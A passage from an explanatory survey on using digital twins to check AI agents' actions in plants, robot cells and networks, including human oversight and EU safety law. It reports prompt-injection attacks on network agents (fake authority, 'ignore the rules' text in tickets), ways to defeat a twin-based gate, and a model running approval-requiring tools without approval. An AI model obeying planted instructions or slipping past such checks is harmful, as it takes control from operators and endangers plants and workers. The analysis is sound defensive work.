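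### Faults that the agent and the twin share

A check is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action in 5% of decisions and the twin misses 2% of these. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, 0.1% of decisions lead to an unsafe action. Now suppose that in 1% of decisions a shared fault makes the agent propose an unsafe action and the twin approve it. The total becomes

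$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \approx 1.1\%$$

This is about eleven times as high. Making the twin ten times better at catching the agent's ordinary mistakes would reduce it only to 1.01%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

A faulty traffic counter could let an unsafe action pass the check. Suppose an operator limits a link to 90 Mbps and the true load is 60 Mbps, but the counter reads 20 Mbps too low and shows 40. The agent proposes to add 40 Mbps of traffic. The twin starts from the same faulty reading and predicts 80 Mbps, so the gate approves. The link then carries 100 Mbps, but the counter shows 80 as predicted, so monitoring doesn't reveal the error either.

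An attacker who alters the counter's data could cause the same error deliberately. Bilal and colleagues recommend comparing telemetry from different sources, checking its format, recording where it came from, and refusing to act when the evidence is too weak. The counter could be compared with the one on the router at the other end of the link, which should show roughly the same traffic.

A plan and its test can also share a fault when one language model writes both the plan and the simulation. If the model that ignored heat losses in the heater experiment had also written a simulator, it might have left them out there too, and the simulator would then have confirmed its forecast. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), one researcher's account of using language models for economic theory, acknowledges the same weakness in mathematical work, where a false intermediate result would go undetected if the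 proposer and the verifier both accepted it.

An object may need more than one twin, each created independently, according to *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report from NIST, the US standards institute. The report takes the idea from highly critical software, where several versions run in parallel and a voter decides on the final output.

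Voting doesn't help if the same sensor feeds every twin, or if every team worked from the same incorrect drawing of the plant. An independent gate would need separate measurements of the quantities that determine safety, and a model that doesn't reuse the agent's data or code. People would also have to write the limits from the original requirements, and the agent would have to be unable to change any of these parts. Duplicating everything would be expensive, so an engineer might start with the quantities that can cause the most harm, such as the pressure in the vessel.

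### Instructions planted in operational data

A language-model agent that diagnoses network problems reads tickets, logs and chat messages, and it may follow an instruction that someone has planted in one of them. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models in 130 invented situations. In each one, the agent had a legitimate task, read one item of operational text and chose one tool. The tools were simulated, so no real network changed.

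Eighty situations contained an attack. Forty were weak attacks that openly told the agent to ignore the rules, and forty were strong attacks that falsely claimed authority or approval. Another ten situations contained a real, approved configuration change, which a good defence should allow. The table shows how often each model's final action was unsafe under attack, and how many approved changes each defence blocked across the three models.

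| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | All three | Approved changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 59% | 93% | 83% | 0 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 64% | 4% | 9% | 26% | 0 of 30 |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 56% | 3% | 6% | 22% | not tested |
| Text marked as untrusted | 49% | 1% | 5% | 18% | not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 29% | 0% | 1% | 10% | not tested |
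| Configuration tool blocked | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30 of 30 |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

Without a defence, weak attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time and strong ones 97.5%. Safety instructions reduced these rates to 13% and 38%. They worked well with Llama, but Qwen still made unsafe choices in almost two-thirds of the attacks, so an operator who changes models has to test the defence again.

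Blocking the configuration tool stopped most attacks, but it also stopped every legitimate change. It did not stop attacks that sought information on the network's internal layout, because the tool for reading the layout remained available. All 12 unsafe actions that got past the block were of this kind.

The last defence in the table is an ordinary program. It allows a configuration change only if the approval record lists the same tool, device and change, has a request number, and shows that the change is approved and the maintenance window is open. Otherwise, it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 valid requests and blocked all 90 with incorrect or missing details.

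None of the 240 attacks got past this program, so the success rate for attacks like these is below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. This result partly reflects the benchmark's design, because no attack could alter the approval records. If somebody had forged or wrongly completed a record, the program could have allowed an unsafe change. Shayoni and colleagues also tested only single decisions and ran each case once with the models' randomness turned off. Larger and newer models may resist planted instructions better.

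The benchmark had no twin, and adding one would not have solved the problem. Reading the network's layout has no effect on traffic, so a simulation would show nothing wrong. An unauthorised firewall change could also leave every connection working. If an agent chooses the twin's tests after reading a ticket, as in Aether, text planted in the ticket could weaken the check. To prevent that, an operator could have ordinary software add a fixed set of tests that the agent can't remove.

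### What a sound gate guarantees

Bilal and colleagues use the term *verification wall* for a boundary between proposing and carrying out an action that no agent can bypass. The gate at this boundary takes a proposed action $a$, the evidence $E$ that the agent has collected, the operator's policies $\Pi$, and the invariants $\mathcal{I}$, which are properties that must always hold:

$$g(a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

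A gate is sound if it never allows an action that would break one of these policies or invariants in its model. This guarantee covers every action the agent could propose, however often it retries and whatever text it has read. But it applies only within the model, so an agent that keeps trying actions can still find one that passes the check and has different effects in the real system.

Bilal and colleagues list four problems that a sound gate doesn't cover: conditions missing from the model, stale evidence, defects in the checker, and equipment that fails to carry out the command correctly. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the base station in one 5G system never passed the command to its scheduler. In such a case, even a correct approval can't ensure the predicted result.

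The list of properties can also be incomplete. It might cover whether traffic arrives, for example, but not how late. An approval should therefore state which properties the gate checked and which model it used, so that people can see what it didn't check.

When proof is impossible, the survey allows a limit on the probability of a violation instead. To show that a gate meets this limit, engineers have to test it on a stated range of incidents and use an independent method to decide whether each action was unsafe. A language model's own estimate of the risk can't replace this test.

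### Attacks on the twin

The twin adds targets that an attacker could compromise to defeat the check. Voas and colleagues list five features of twins that need special attention to security.

- A twin relies on many cheap, networked sensors, which may be vulnerable or send untrustworthy data.
- It gathers their measurements in one place, so an attacker who breaks into the twin gets all the data about the object.
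- Operators see the object through the twin, and a false picture could lead them to damage it or hide what the attacker is doing.
- A twin that can control the object gives an attacker the same controls, in a form that is easier to use than the raw signals.
- Common standards allow many systems to access and control twins, so the standards themselves have to provide for security.

Linked twins can also pass corrupted data to each other. A false temperature from a pump's twin could make the whole plant's twin approve an unsafe flow. Voas and colleagues suggest checking the data that passes between twins against stated conditions. This would catch a temperature of 900 degrees in a water pipe, but not a plausible reading that is 10 degrees too low.

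An attacker who can read the twin but not change it could still copy it and test millions of unsafe actions on the copy until one passed, without using any of the agent's permitted attempts. Operators therefore have reason to keep the twin confidential as well as protect it from changes.

Voas and colleagues propose publishing a hash of the twin's definition so that users can detect tampering. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. Since an attacker could alter the published hash too, they suggest storing it on a blockchain or keeping identical copies of the twin offline. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the definition since its publication, but not that the definition was correct or that the live data entering the twin is genuine.

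## What the twin does for the people who work with agents

A worker standing beside a robot arm has no time to read a display and needs the arm to slow down or stop before it hits anyone, so a twin has to be fast to help. An operator who approves an agent's proposals from a control room is further from the danger and may have minutes to decide. The operator has to notice when a proposal is wrong, and mainly needs the twin to show the right evidence.

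### How much distance a robot needs

ISO/TS 15066 is the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. In one of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between a person and the robot, and the robot slows down so that it can always stop before contact. According to *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), an observer system outside the robot does the measuring. A twin that tracks people could be part of that system.

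The smallest safe distance at any moment is the protective separation distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes from the specification as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table uses the numbers from a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). A person walks at $v_h = 1.6$ metres per second towards a robot moving at $v_r = 1$ metre per second. The robot takes $T_r = 0.2$ seconds to react and $T_s = 0.5$ seconds to brake.

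| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | 1.12 m |
| $S_r$ | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, $v_r T_r$ | 0.20 m |
| $S_s$ | how far the robot moves while braking | 0.25 m |
| $C$ | allowance for how far a person can reach towards the robot | 0.33 m, including $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ |
| $Z_d$ | error in the person's measured position | included above |
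| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's position | included above |
| $S_p$ | protective separation distance | 1.90 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when no sensor measures the person's speed, and 2.0 when the person is within half a metre. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, also uses 1.6 for three-dimensional detection zones. Assuming a lower speed shortens the distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 metres per second for a small workspace with a slow robot arm, which gives a distance of about 0.35 metres. At 1.6, the distance for the same arm would be about 0.53 metres.

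A robot needs more distance from a person when its braking is delayed, because both keep moving in the meantime. In the worked example, every extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 centimetres. Weaker brakes also add distance, and a robot that could brake only half as hard would need 2.95 metres instead of 1.90. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors among the things that change these values in operation. In its example, a robot 2.0 metres from a person seems to have 10 centimetres to spare, but under that day's conditions it is 86 centimetres too close.

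A twin that tracks the robot's braking from day to day could detect such a change. The paper advises engineers to compare the measurements with ranges they have validated instead of putting them straight into the formula as exact values, because one optimistic estimate of the brakes would let the robot come closer.

A robot doesn't have to stop as soon as somebody approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner watches an inner protective field with boundary $d_0$ and an outer warning field with boundary $d_1$. Between the two, the robot runs at a fraction of its normal speed that depends on the person's distance $d$:

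$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

If the boundaries are at 1.9 and 2.9 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2.4 metres away. Slowing down also reduces the distance the robot needs, to 1.21 metres at half speed in the worked example.

### Following a worker's body

*A Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Architecture* (Christopher and Sajeev, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a digital twin of a drone assembly station that includes the worker. Two cameras locate 17 points on the worker's body 20 times a second. Software sends the positions to a simulation of the station, where a jointed figure copies the worker's movements. When the figure comes near the simulated conveyor, the conveyor slows from its normal setting of 70% to 50%, and it stops if the figure comes closer still. After an emergency stop, the conveyor restarts only if a supervisor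 presses a button and nobody is in the danger zone.

A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 8 centimetres in the 50 milliseconds between two frames. The measured delay from camera to simulation was about 100 milliseconds, and the safety response took less than 50. If somebody steps forward just after a frame, the three delays could add up to 200 milliseconds, during which the person moves 32 centimetres. Those 200 milliseconds use up the entire reaction time in the worked example and leave no time for a real robot's own controller.

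The delay can also be longer than usual. To keep the figure steady, the software discards frames in which the worker's position is uncertain, up to three in a row, and holds the last good pose. Three discarded frames add 150 milliseconds, in which the worker can walk 24 centimetres. Christopher and Sajeev compare their response time of under 50 milliseconds with the 10 to 30 milliseconds of a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops a machine when somebody breaks one. But their response time leaves out the 100 milliseconds that the data take to reach the simulation. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the distance calculation has to use the worst-case response time of every component rather than a typical one.

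The thesis reports accuracy as jitter, which its software reduced from about 2.5 centimetres to less than 0.5 at the figure's pelvis. Jitter doesn't give the $Z_d$ in the formula, because a perfectly steady figure can still be 10 centimetres from the worker's true position. The researchers calibrated the positions by having people stand at known points, then checked the alignment by eye.

Several design choices would matter more than the jitter if the system had to protect somebody.

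- The software measures distance from the pelvis, although an outstretched hand can be much closer to the machine. It checks separately for a hand on the conveyor, but only the right hand.
- It follows one worker. A second person in the area doesn't move the figure, so the simulated conveyor wouldn't stop for them.
- A worker in the warning zone can restore the conveyor's normal speed by raising the right hand for three seconds. This avoids needless slowdowns, but it removes the protection on the word of the person it protects.

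According to the abstract, the system met all its performance targets, but connection stability was 85% against a target of 95%. A safety function has to stop the machine when data is missing. The conveyor in these tests was also simulated, so the results don't include the time a real machine takes to stop.

A similar study, *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human-Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT** (2025), tried to anticipate a person's movements around a robot arm. It ran 60 trials in a twin, with the person standing near the robot's base, walking past it, or partly hidden from view. The planner chose a new path when the predicted movement brought the person too close. The smallest clearance between the arm and the person's joints was 27.5 centimetres, and the delay from prediction to movement was under 200 milliseconds. In 200 milliseconds, a person walking at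 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres, which is more than that clearance. The planner therefore depends on correct predictions, and a sudden turn towards the robot is hard to predict. These trials were also simulated, so they don't show how closely a real arm would have followed the plan.

On this evidence, the twin is better suited to planning the protective fields than to triggering the stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes using it for planning while the laser scanner still stops the robot. Cameras record where people walk, and software maps how often they occupy each spot. The software then proposes new fields and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. A tracking delay of a few seconds does no harm in planning, but the map can't show a route that somebody takes for the first time during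 an emergency.

### What an operator can see and do

An operator needs enough information to disagree with the agent. Suppose the agent at the chemical plant proposes raising the pump's target flow from 40 to 45 cubic metres an hour. A useful display would show the predicted pressure of 8.6 bar beside the limit of 9, a likely range such as 8.4 to 8.8, and the age of the readings behind the forecast. It could also offer a smaller increase, such as to 43 cubic metres an hour, with a predicted pressure of 8.5 bar. The operator could then approve the proposal, refuse it, choose the smaller increase or stop the agent. If the operator enters a different flow, the twin has to test it, because the earlier result applies only to 45.

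One way to obtain the range is to run the simulation several times. In *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a twin predicts whether objects will collapse when a robot or a person sets one down. It runs four simulations with different values for properties such as mass and friction, and uses the share of runs that end in collapse as the predicted risk. With four runs, the predicted risk can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true risk is 20%, there is a 41% chance that none of the runs ends in collapse. A display that showed "collapse in 0 of 4 runs" would therefore be more accurate than one that showed "0%", which suggests more certainty than four runs can give.

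The paper includes a user study that tests whether people place objects more successfully when they see these predictions. The study does not test whether they notice when a prediction is wrong.

### From approving plans to supervising agents

A twin can also show operators what the agents themselves are doing. *From Automation to Autonomy* describes a twin of this kind that Miadowicz, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) built at the German Aerospace Center for a solar power plant in Jülich, where about 2,000 mirrors focus sunlight on a tower. One of the plant's two agents uses weather forecasts and a simplified model of the plant to work out an operating schedule and target temperatures. The other controls the mirrors and the equipment in the tower to meet those targets.

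Before the project, the planning agent sent a recommendation to an operator, who decided whether to follow it and configured the control agent by hand. The planning agent now writes its targets into the twin, and the change automatically triggers the control agent. The operator watches dashboards, receives alerts and can start or stop an agent's tasks.

The twin describes each agent in a standard format that lists what the agent can do, how to call it and what it is doing now. This makes the agents much easier to supervise, because operators previously had to infer their activity from the plant's instruments and scattered logs. But the twin doesn't predict what a plan will do. The only forecast comes from the planning agent's own model, so a mistake in that model affects the plan, and no second model checks the plan for such mistakes.

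The new arrangement reacts faster to changing weather because nobody has to re-enter the targets, but it also removes the step where a person could reject a poor plan. Events such as a failed task or a value beyond a threshold trigger the alerts, so a plan that runs smoothly but wastes half the day's sunshine might not trigger one.

In a 30-hour test, the twin answered requests in about 40 milliseconds on average, with no errors. If errors occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as about one every ten hours, at 95% confidence. Miadowicz and colleagues checked that each function for operators, such as the dashboard and the stop command, was available. They didn't measure whether operators understood the plant better or intervened in time.

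### An assistant for the Greek power grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for power-grid operators that includes human approval in its process. The assistant connects a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. An operator asks a question in plain language, and the model chooses among nine approved tools, which retrieve measurements, simulate power flows or start forecasts. Ordinary software between the model and the twin checks every tool call.

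Three of the tools, which simulate the loss of power lines and start new forecasts, require approval. When the model proposes using one, the operator sees a prompt and has to confirm it with a separate action, so typing "yes, go ahead" in the chat isn't enough. The approval works once, for one user, one tool and one exact set of inputs, and expires after 300 seconds by default. None of these tools operates anything on the real grid, so the experiment tests the approval procedure only on actions that could do little damage.

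The software also controls the numbers that operators see. The language model can't write a figure itself. It has to refer to a result from the twin, and the software inserts that result with its unit, time and source. If a simulation fails to produce a result, the display shows the assessment as unavailable rather than showing zero violations, which an operator could mistake for good news.

In 590 test runs, the assistant completed 93.7% of the tasks, and the controlling software enforced its rules every time. No tool that required approval ran without it, even when a request included a false claim of authority. When the researchers ran the same language model without the controlling software, the model executed all 45 requests that needed approval without waiting for it, and the twin's results fully supported the numbers in only 39% of the model's answers.

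The rules don't ensure that the assistant does what the operator asked. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval cases, the operator's request named two power lines and the model's proposal contained only one. The approval procedure still worked correctly, because it ensures that the action matches the proposal. Only someone who read the proposal carefully would have noticed the missing line.

In another 11 of 310 runs, the assistant called the wrong tool or gave it the wrong inputs. For instance, it retrieved the forecast for solar power instead of wind, or simulated the neighbouring hour. Each answer contained a real, correctly labelled number from the twin, but not the one requested.

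A number copied faithfully from the simulation can still be physically wrong. The twin divides the country's measured demand equally among 20 points on the network for its simulations. Real demand is uneven, so the actual power flow on a line may differ from the one shown.

### Whether people notice a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an operator to follow bad advice, for example by approving the proposal with the missing power line, or to overlook a problem, such as the wasteful plan at the solar plant, because no alarm sounded.

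No study of the twin systems described so far measured how often operators make either error. A script played the operator in the Greek tests and approved the proposals. Ko and Lin played the operators themselves on their simulated sorting lines. In Aether a person decides whether to deploy a change, but the published results cover only the system's verdicts. The closest control-room evidence is therefore the list of errors in the Greek tests, which shows what an operator would have to catch but not how many operators would catch it. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test this in a simulated control room, where the same operators will work with and without the assistant. They intend to measure speed, errors, how well trust matches the assistant's reliability, and whether operators notice answers taken from the wrong source.

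Until such results exist, a simple calculation can show when misplaced trust would do more harm than the twin does good. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are unsafe, and an operator working alone catches 80% of the unsafe ones, so ten get through. If a gate with a twin first stops 98% of the unsafe proposals, only one reaches the operator. Even if the operator trusts the twin completely and approves everything, one unsafe action gets through instead of ten.

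The result depends on how good the gate is. If the operator stops checking, the gate has to catch more than 80% of the unsafe proposals to do better than the operator alone. A gate that catches 60% would let 20 through, twice as many as before. A mediocre twin with a convincing display could therefore make a plant less safe, and the twin's own test results would not show this.

The gate also means the operator sees only proposals that have passed the simulation. These include the unsafe one, whose forecast looks as reassuring as those of the 950 safe ones. Showing that forecast in more detail, or as a realistic animation, doesn't help the operator find the error. The operator needs information that the twin didn't use or couldn't judge, such as a reading from a separate gauge, the age of the data, or a plain statement of how the agent interpreted the request. The source line in the Greek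 assistant helps because an operator who asked about wind can see the word "solar" there.

A company can measure its operators' vigilance by planting faulty proposals in training simulator exercises. If operators catch all of 60 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident that they miss less than about 5% of such faults. The figure holds only for faults like the planted ones, and people may be more alert during an exercise than on an ordinary night shift.

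### Approving every action or only the exceptions

Approval of every action gives a person the chance to stop any mistake, but it limits how many actions an agent can take. If a review takes $s$ seconds on average and reviews occupy a share $\rho$ of the operator's time, the average time from proposal to decision is

$$T = \frac{s}{1 - \rho}$$

In a standard queue model, proposals arrive at random and review times vary randomly. If reviews average 30 seconds and 60 proposals arrive an hour, the operator is busy half the time and the average decision takes a minute, including the wait. At 108 proposals an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to five minutes. About 37% of the proposals would then exceed the Greek assistant's 300-second limit and expire. The rest would rely on readings that are several minutes old, and an operator with a growing queue has a strong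 incentive to read less carefully.

People cannot approve each decision a fast agent makes. An xApp on a 10-millisecond cycle makes 3,000 decisions in the 30 seconds a person might take to review one, so people can approve only the agent's policy or limits.

With approval by exception, a person reviews only the cases that the gate flags as uncertain or especially risky. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of a Simplex-style gate, these were 15% of all decisions. At that rate, 108 proposals an hour would produce about 16 reviews, or 8 minutes of work, and the average decision would take about 35 seconds.

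Even an operator with a light workload is too slow for some faults. If the pressure in the pump's vessel is 8.6 bar and rises by 0.05 bar per second, it reaches the 9-bar limit in 8 seconds. An operator who is busy with another task may need longer than that just to identify the alarm. The automatic fallback has to act first and keep the plant safe while the operator decides what to do.

Approval by exception is also weakest against confident mistakes, because a false pass with a narrow predicted range looks routine and nobody reviews it. Having people review a random 5% of routine approvals would add about five reviews an hour in the example. This would catch few individual mistakes, but over several months it would show how often the gate is wrong.

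The two methods suit different actions. A person should approve each action that is rare, slow and hard to undo, such as a change to the routers of a large network, where a few minutes' delay does little harm. Approval by exception is better suited to frequent actions that software can reverse, provided they stay within limits that people have set in advance. The daily schedule at the solar plant seems a good candidate for individual approval, because one review a day takes little effort. The small corrections for passing clouds could still run automatically.

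The right number of requests may also depend on how tired or busy the operator is. In *A Digital Twin Driven Human-Centric Ecosystem for Industry 5.0*, Villani, Picone and colleagues propose a twin of the operator that uses wearable sensors to estimate the person's physical, emotional and mental state so that machines can adapt to it. A control room could use such a twin to hold back routine requests from an overloaded operator or pass urgent ones to a colleague. It would also give the employer a continuous record of an employee's stress. Christopher and Sajeev raise a similar concern about their cameras and say a real factory would need workers' informed consent and clear rules on how it uses and keeps the data. Their own system stores no record of the worker's movements.

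## What evidence would justify relying on a twin for safety

A company that wants to let its agent act without human approval because a twin checks every command would have to show how often that check fails. Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems already have rules for this, known as functional safety. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers protective functions that electrical or programmable equipment performs.

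### Independence, failure probability and control of changes

Under IEC 61508, engineers start from a hazard and define a safety function against it, such as stopping the pump before the pressure in its vessel reaches 9 bar. They then work out how reliable the function has to be and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table shows two of these levels. In the table, a demand is an occasion when the function has to act.

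| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

The per-demand figures apply to functions that have to act at most once a year, and the hourly figures apply to those that act more often. A gate in front of a busy agent would need to meet the hourly figures, which is much harder. If the agent makes one dangerous proposal a day and the gate misses 1 in 1,000, a dangerous command gets through about every 24,000 hours, or about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ times an hour. That is too often even for SIL 1, which allows fewer than $10^{-5}$ failures an hour. To reach SIL 2, the gate would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 42,000 dangerous proposals.

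Engineers also have to keep the safety function independent of the ordinary controller, unless they build that controller to the same standard, because one fault could otherwise both raise the pressure and disable the protection against it. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective layer in the ordinary control system. A company would struggle to justify claiming more for a twin that shares a server and sensors with the agent.

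Engineers can use the failure rates of parts to estimate how often hardware fails. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults come from mistakes in specification, design or coding. The standard therefore prescribes how to develop and test software, more strictly at higher levels. After any change, engineers have to analyse what it could affect and test those parts again.

Relying on a twin for safety is harder to justify if the twin changes continually, though how much harder depends on what changes. A new pressure reading is only an input, like those a shutdown system receives. Recalibrating the twin each night to account for dirt in a filter is more serious, because the same readings can then lead to a different decision. Engineers could test the whole permitted range of the filter setting in advance and have the software reject any value outside it. Retraining a neural network inside the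 twin produces new software, which needs new tests. Rerunning 3,000 recorded cases would take about four minutes with the 85-millisecond check that Ghassemi and colleagues measured, but almost six days with Ko and Lin's 164-second simulation.

### How many tests without a failure are enough

If a gate misses each dangerous proposal with probability $p$, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of stopping $n$ in a row. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

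$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A company therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the gate misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the gate fails once, the company needs about 4,700 demands. The table applies this calculation to published tests.

| Test | Cases the software should have stopped | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
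|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTwin's gate on a radio link | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Ko and Lin's invalid inputs | 8 | 1 | 47% |
| Liu and colleagues' version check | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Shayoni and colleagues' check against approval records | 90 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' guard for leased resources | 259 | 0 | 1.2% |
| WirelessOpsAgent's data checks, per language model | 400 | 0 | 0.75% |

Only OpenTwin's test, with its single unsafe case, compared a twin's forecasts with real equipment. The four largest tests didn't involve forecasts at all.

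The limit of 0.75% would fall within the SIL 2 range per demand, but the calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the software will meet in operation. Lu and colleagues instead made up the data faults for WirelessOpsAgent. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If software always gives the same answer to a case, running that case 3,000 times counts as one test. The 259 attempts to break a lease came from 72 runs, and if the attempts within a run tend to succeed or fail together, the limit for those attempts is closer to 4%.

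The software must also stay the same throughout the test. If an agent makes one dangerous proposal a week, 3,000 demands would take 58 years to accumulate, and no twin will go unchanged for that long. Engineers would have to create most of the dangerous cases on a test rig, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. The correct answer for each case has to come from the rig, or at least from an independent model, because comparing the twin with itself wouldn't expose its errors.

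### The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto

The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry association with over 200 members, published *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026) in February 2026. It sets out ten "laws" for agents in safety-critical operations. The lead author, Pieter van Schalkwyk, works for XMPro, a vendor of such systems, so he has a commercial interest in what buyers ask for. The document carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the Consortium's.

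One law requires deterministic validation. A language model may give different answers to the same question, but the software that validates its proposals must behave the same way whenever the plant is in the same state. An engineer can test this by saving a state and a proposal, replaying them together and comparing the results. The proposal has to be saved because, from the same state, the model might propose a flow of 43 cubic metres an hour on one run and 45 on the next, and a deterministic validator could approve both, so the results could differ. Passing this test doesn't show that a validator is correct, since one that wrongly approved 9.3 bar every time would also pass.

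Another law separates reasoning from actuation. The agent may only submit a plan, and other software decides what to carry out, so the agent has no direct path to a valve or motor. The obvious test is to try to open a valve with the agent's credentials. For this law, the checklist for buyers lists only control-flow diagrams and evidence of supported protocols. It mentions penetration tests separately, under security threats.

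People must also be able to override the agent immediately. If conditions get worse, control passes in steps from full agent control to closer supervision, fixed rules, manual operation with the agent's advice, and finally full manual control. Safety-critical functions must switch to a backup within 5 seconds. This limit is easy to test but may be too slow, because a pressure rising at 0.05 bar per second rises 0.25 bar in that time. For emergencies that need a response in under a second, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley rely on conventional controllers and safety systems.

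An agent gains autonomy in stages. It first monitors the plant for three to six months, then advises operators, then coordinates maintenance, and finally controls the plant within set limits. The advisory stage succeeds if operators accept more than 60% of recommendations, and the last stage succeeds if people intervene less than 5% of the time. Both figures measure how much people trust the agent, not whether it is safe. Operators who approved everything without reading it would meet both targets. No stage sets a maximum rate of false passes.

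Before handover, the agent has to run autonomously on site for at least 15 days. If it made one dangerous proposal a day for 15 days and the gate stopped them all, the upper limit on the gate's miss rate would still be 18%.

The rules on learning come closer to functional safety. Nothing an agent learns may take effect automatically. The new behaviour first runs alongside the plant without controlling it, then goes through tests in a digital twin, formal approval and a gradual rollout. Changes to safety rules, AI models, prompts, levels of autonomy and infrastructure need approval, but the list doesn't include recalibrating the twin used for the tests.

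The manifesto promises safety that is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted". It lists IEC 61508 as a related standard but sets no integrity level or maximum failure probability. Even if every command has to pass the gate, the gate's forecast can be wrong, and how often that happens can only be expressed as a probability. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's companion article, *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, leaves developing compliance tests to a later phase.

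### What EU law requires of safety software

The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to new machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace it on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to the law firm guide *UK Machinery Legislation* (Gowling WLG, 2026).

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Software sold separately to perform a safety function can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people and the machine can run without it. A twin that slows a robot arm near workers could meet this definition.

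Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A twin that retrains itself on live data would probably belong in this category. The rule is less clear about a neural network that stays fixed after release. The category refers to "self-evolving behaviour", but Gowling WLG take the rule to cover any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

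The Regulation also says that losing a network connection must not create a hazard, and that a machine's protective devices must then keep working or stop the machine. A robot whose twin runs on a remote server must therefore remain safe when it can't reach the twin. Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, but they count as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't use the stop button to justify a weak gate.

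The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the official text.

| AI system | Date | Where the duties come from |
|---|---|---|
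| High-risk because of its use, such as in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |
| Safety component of certain products, such as pressure equipment, that need an outside assessor | 2 August 2028 | AI Act |
| High-risk safety component of machinery | by 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added the requirements |

Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. Until the Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can show that they meet these requirements by following the standards written for the AI Act.

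The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that moving machinery out of the Act leaves workers without equivalent AI rules for up to two years. But the Omnibus also postponed the duties for other products to August 2028, so machinery would probably have had to wait anyway. The move creates an additional gap only if the Commission adopts the equivalent rules late or leaves something out of them.

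The amended AI Act also clarifies that AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if a company uses it only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or automation. A vendor therefore can't avoid these duties just by calling the twin an optimisation tool. The duties apply only to AI systems, however, and a twin built entirely from equations that engineers wrote by hand might not be one.

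### What telecom rules require of a network twin

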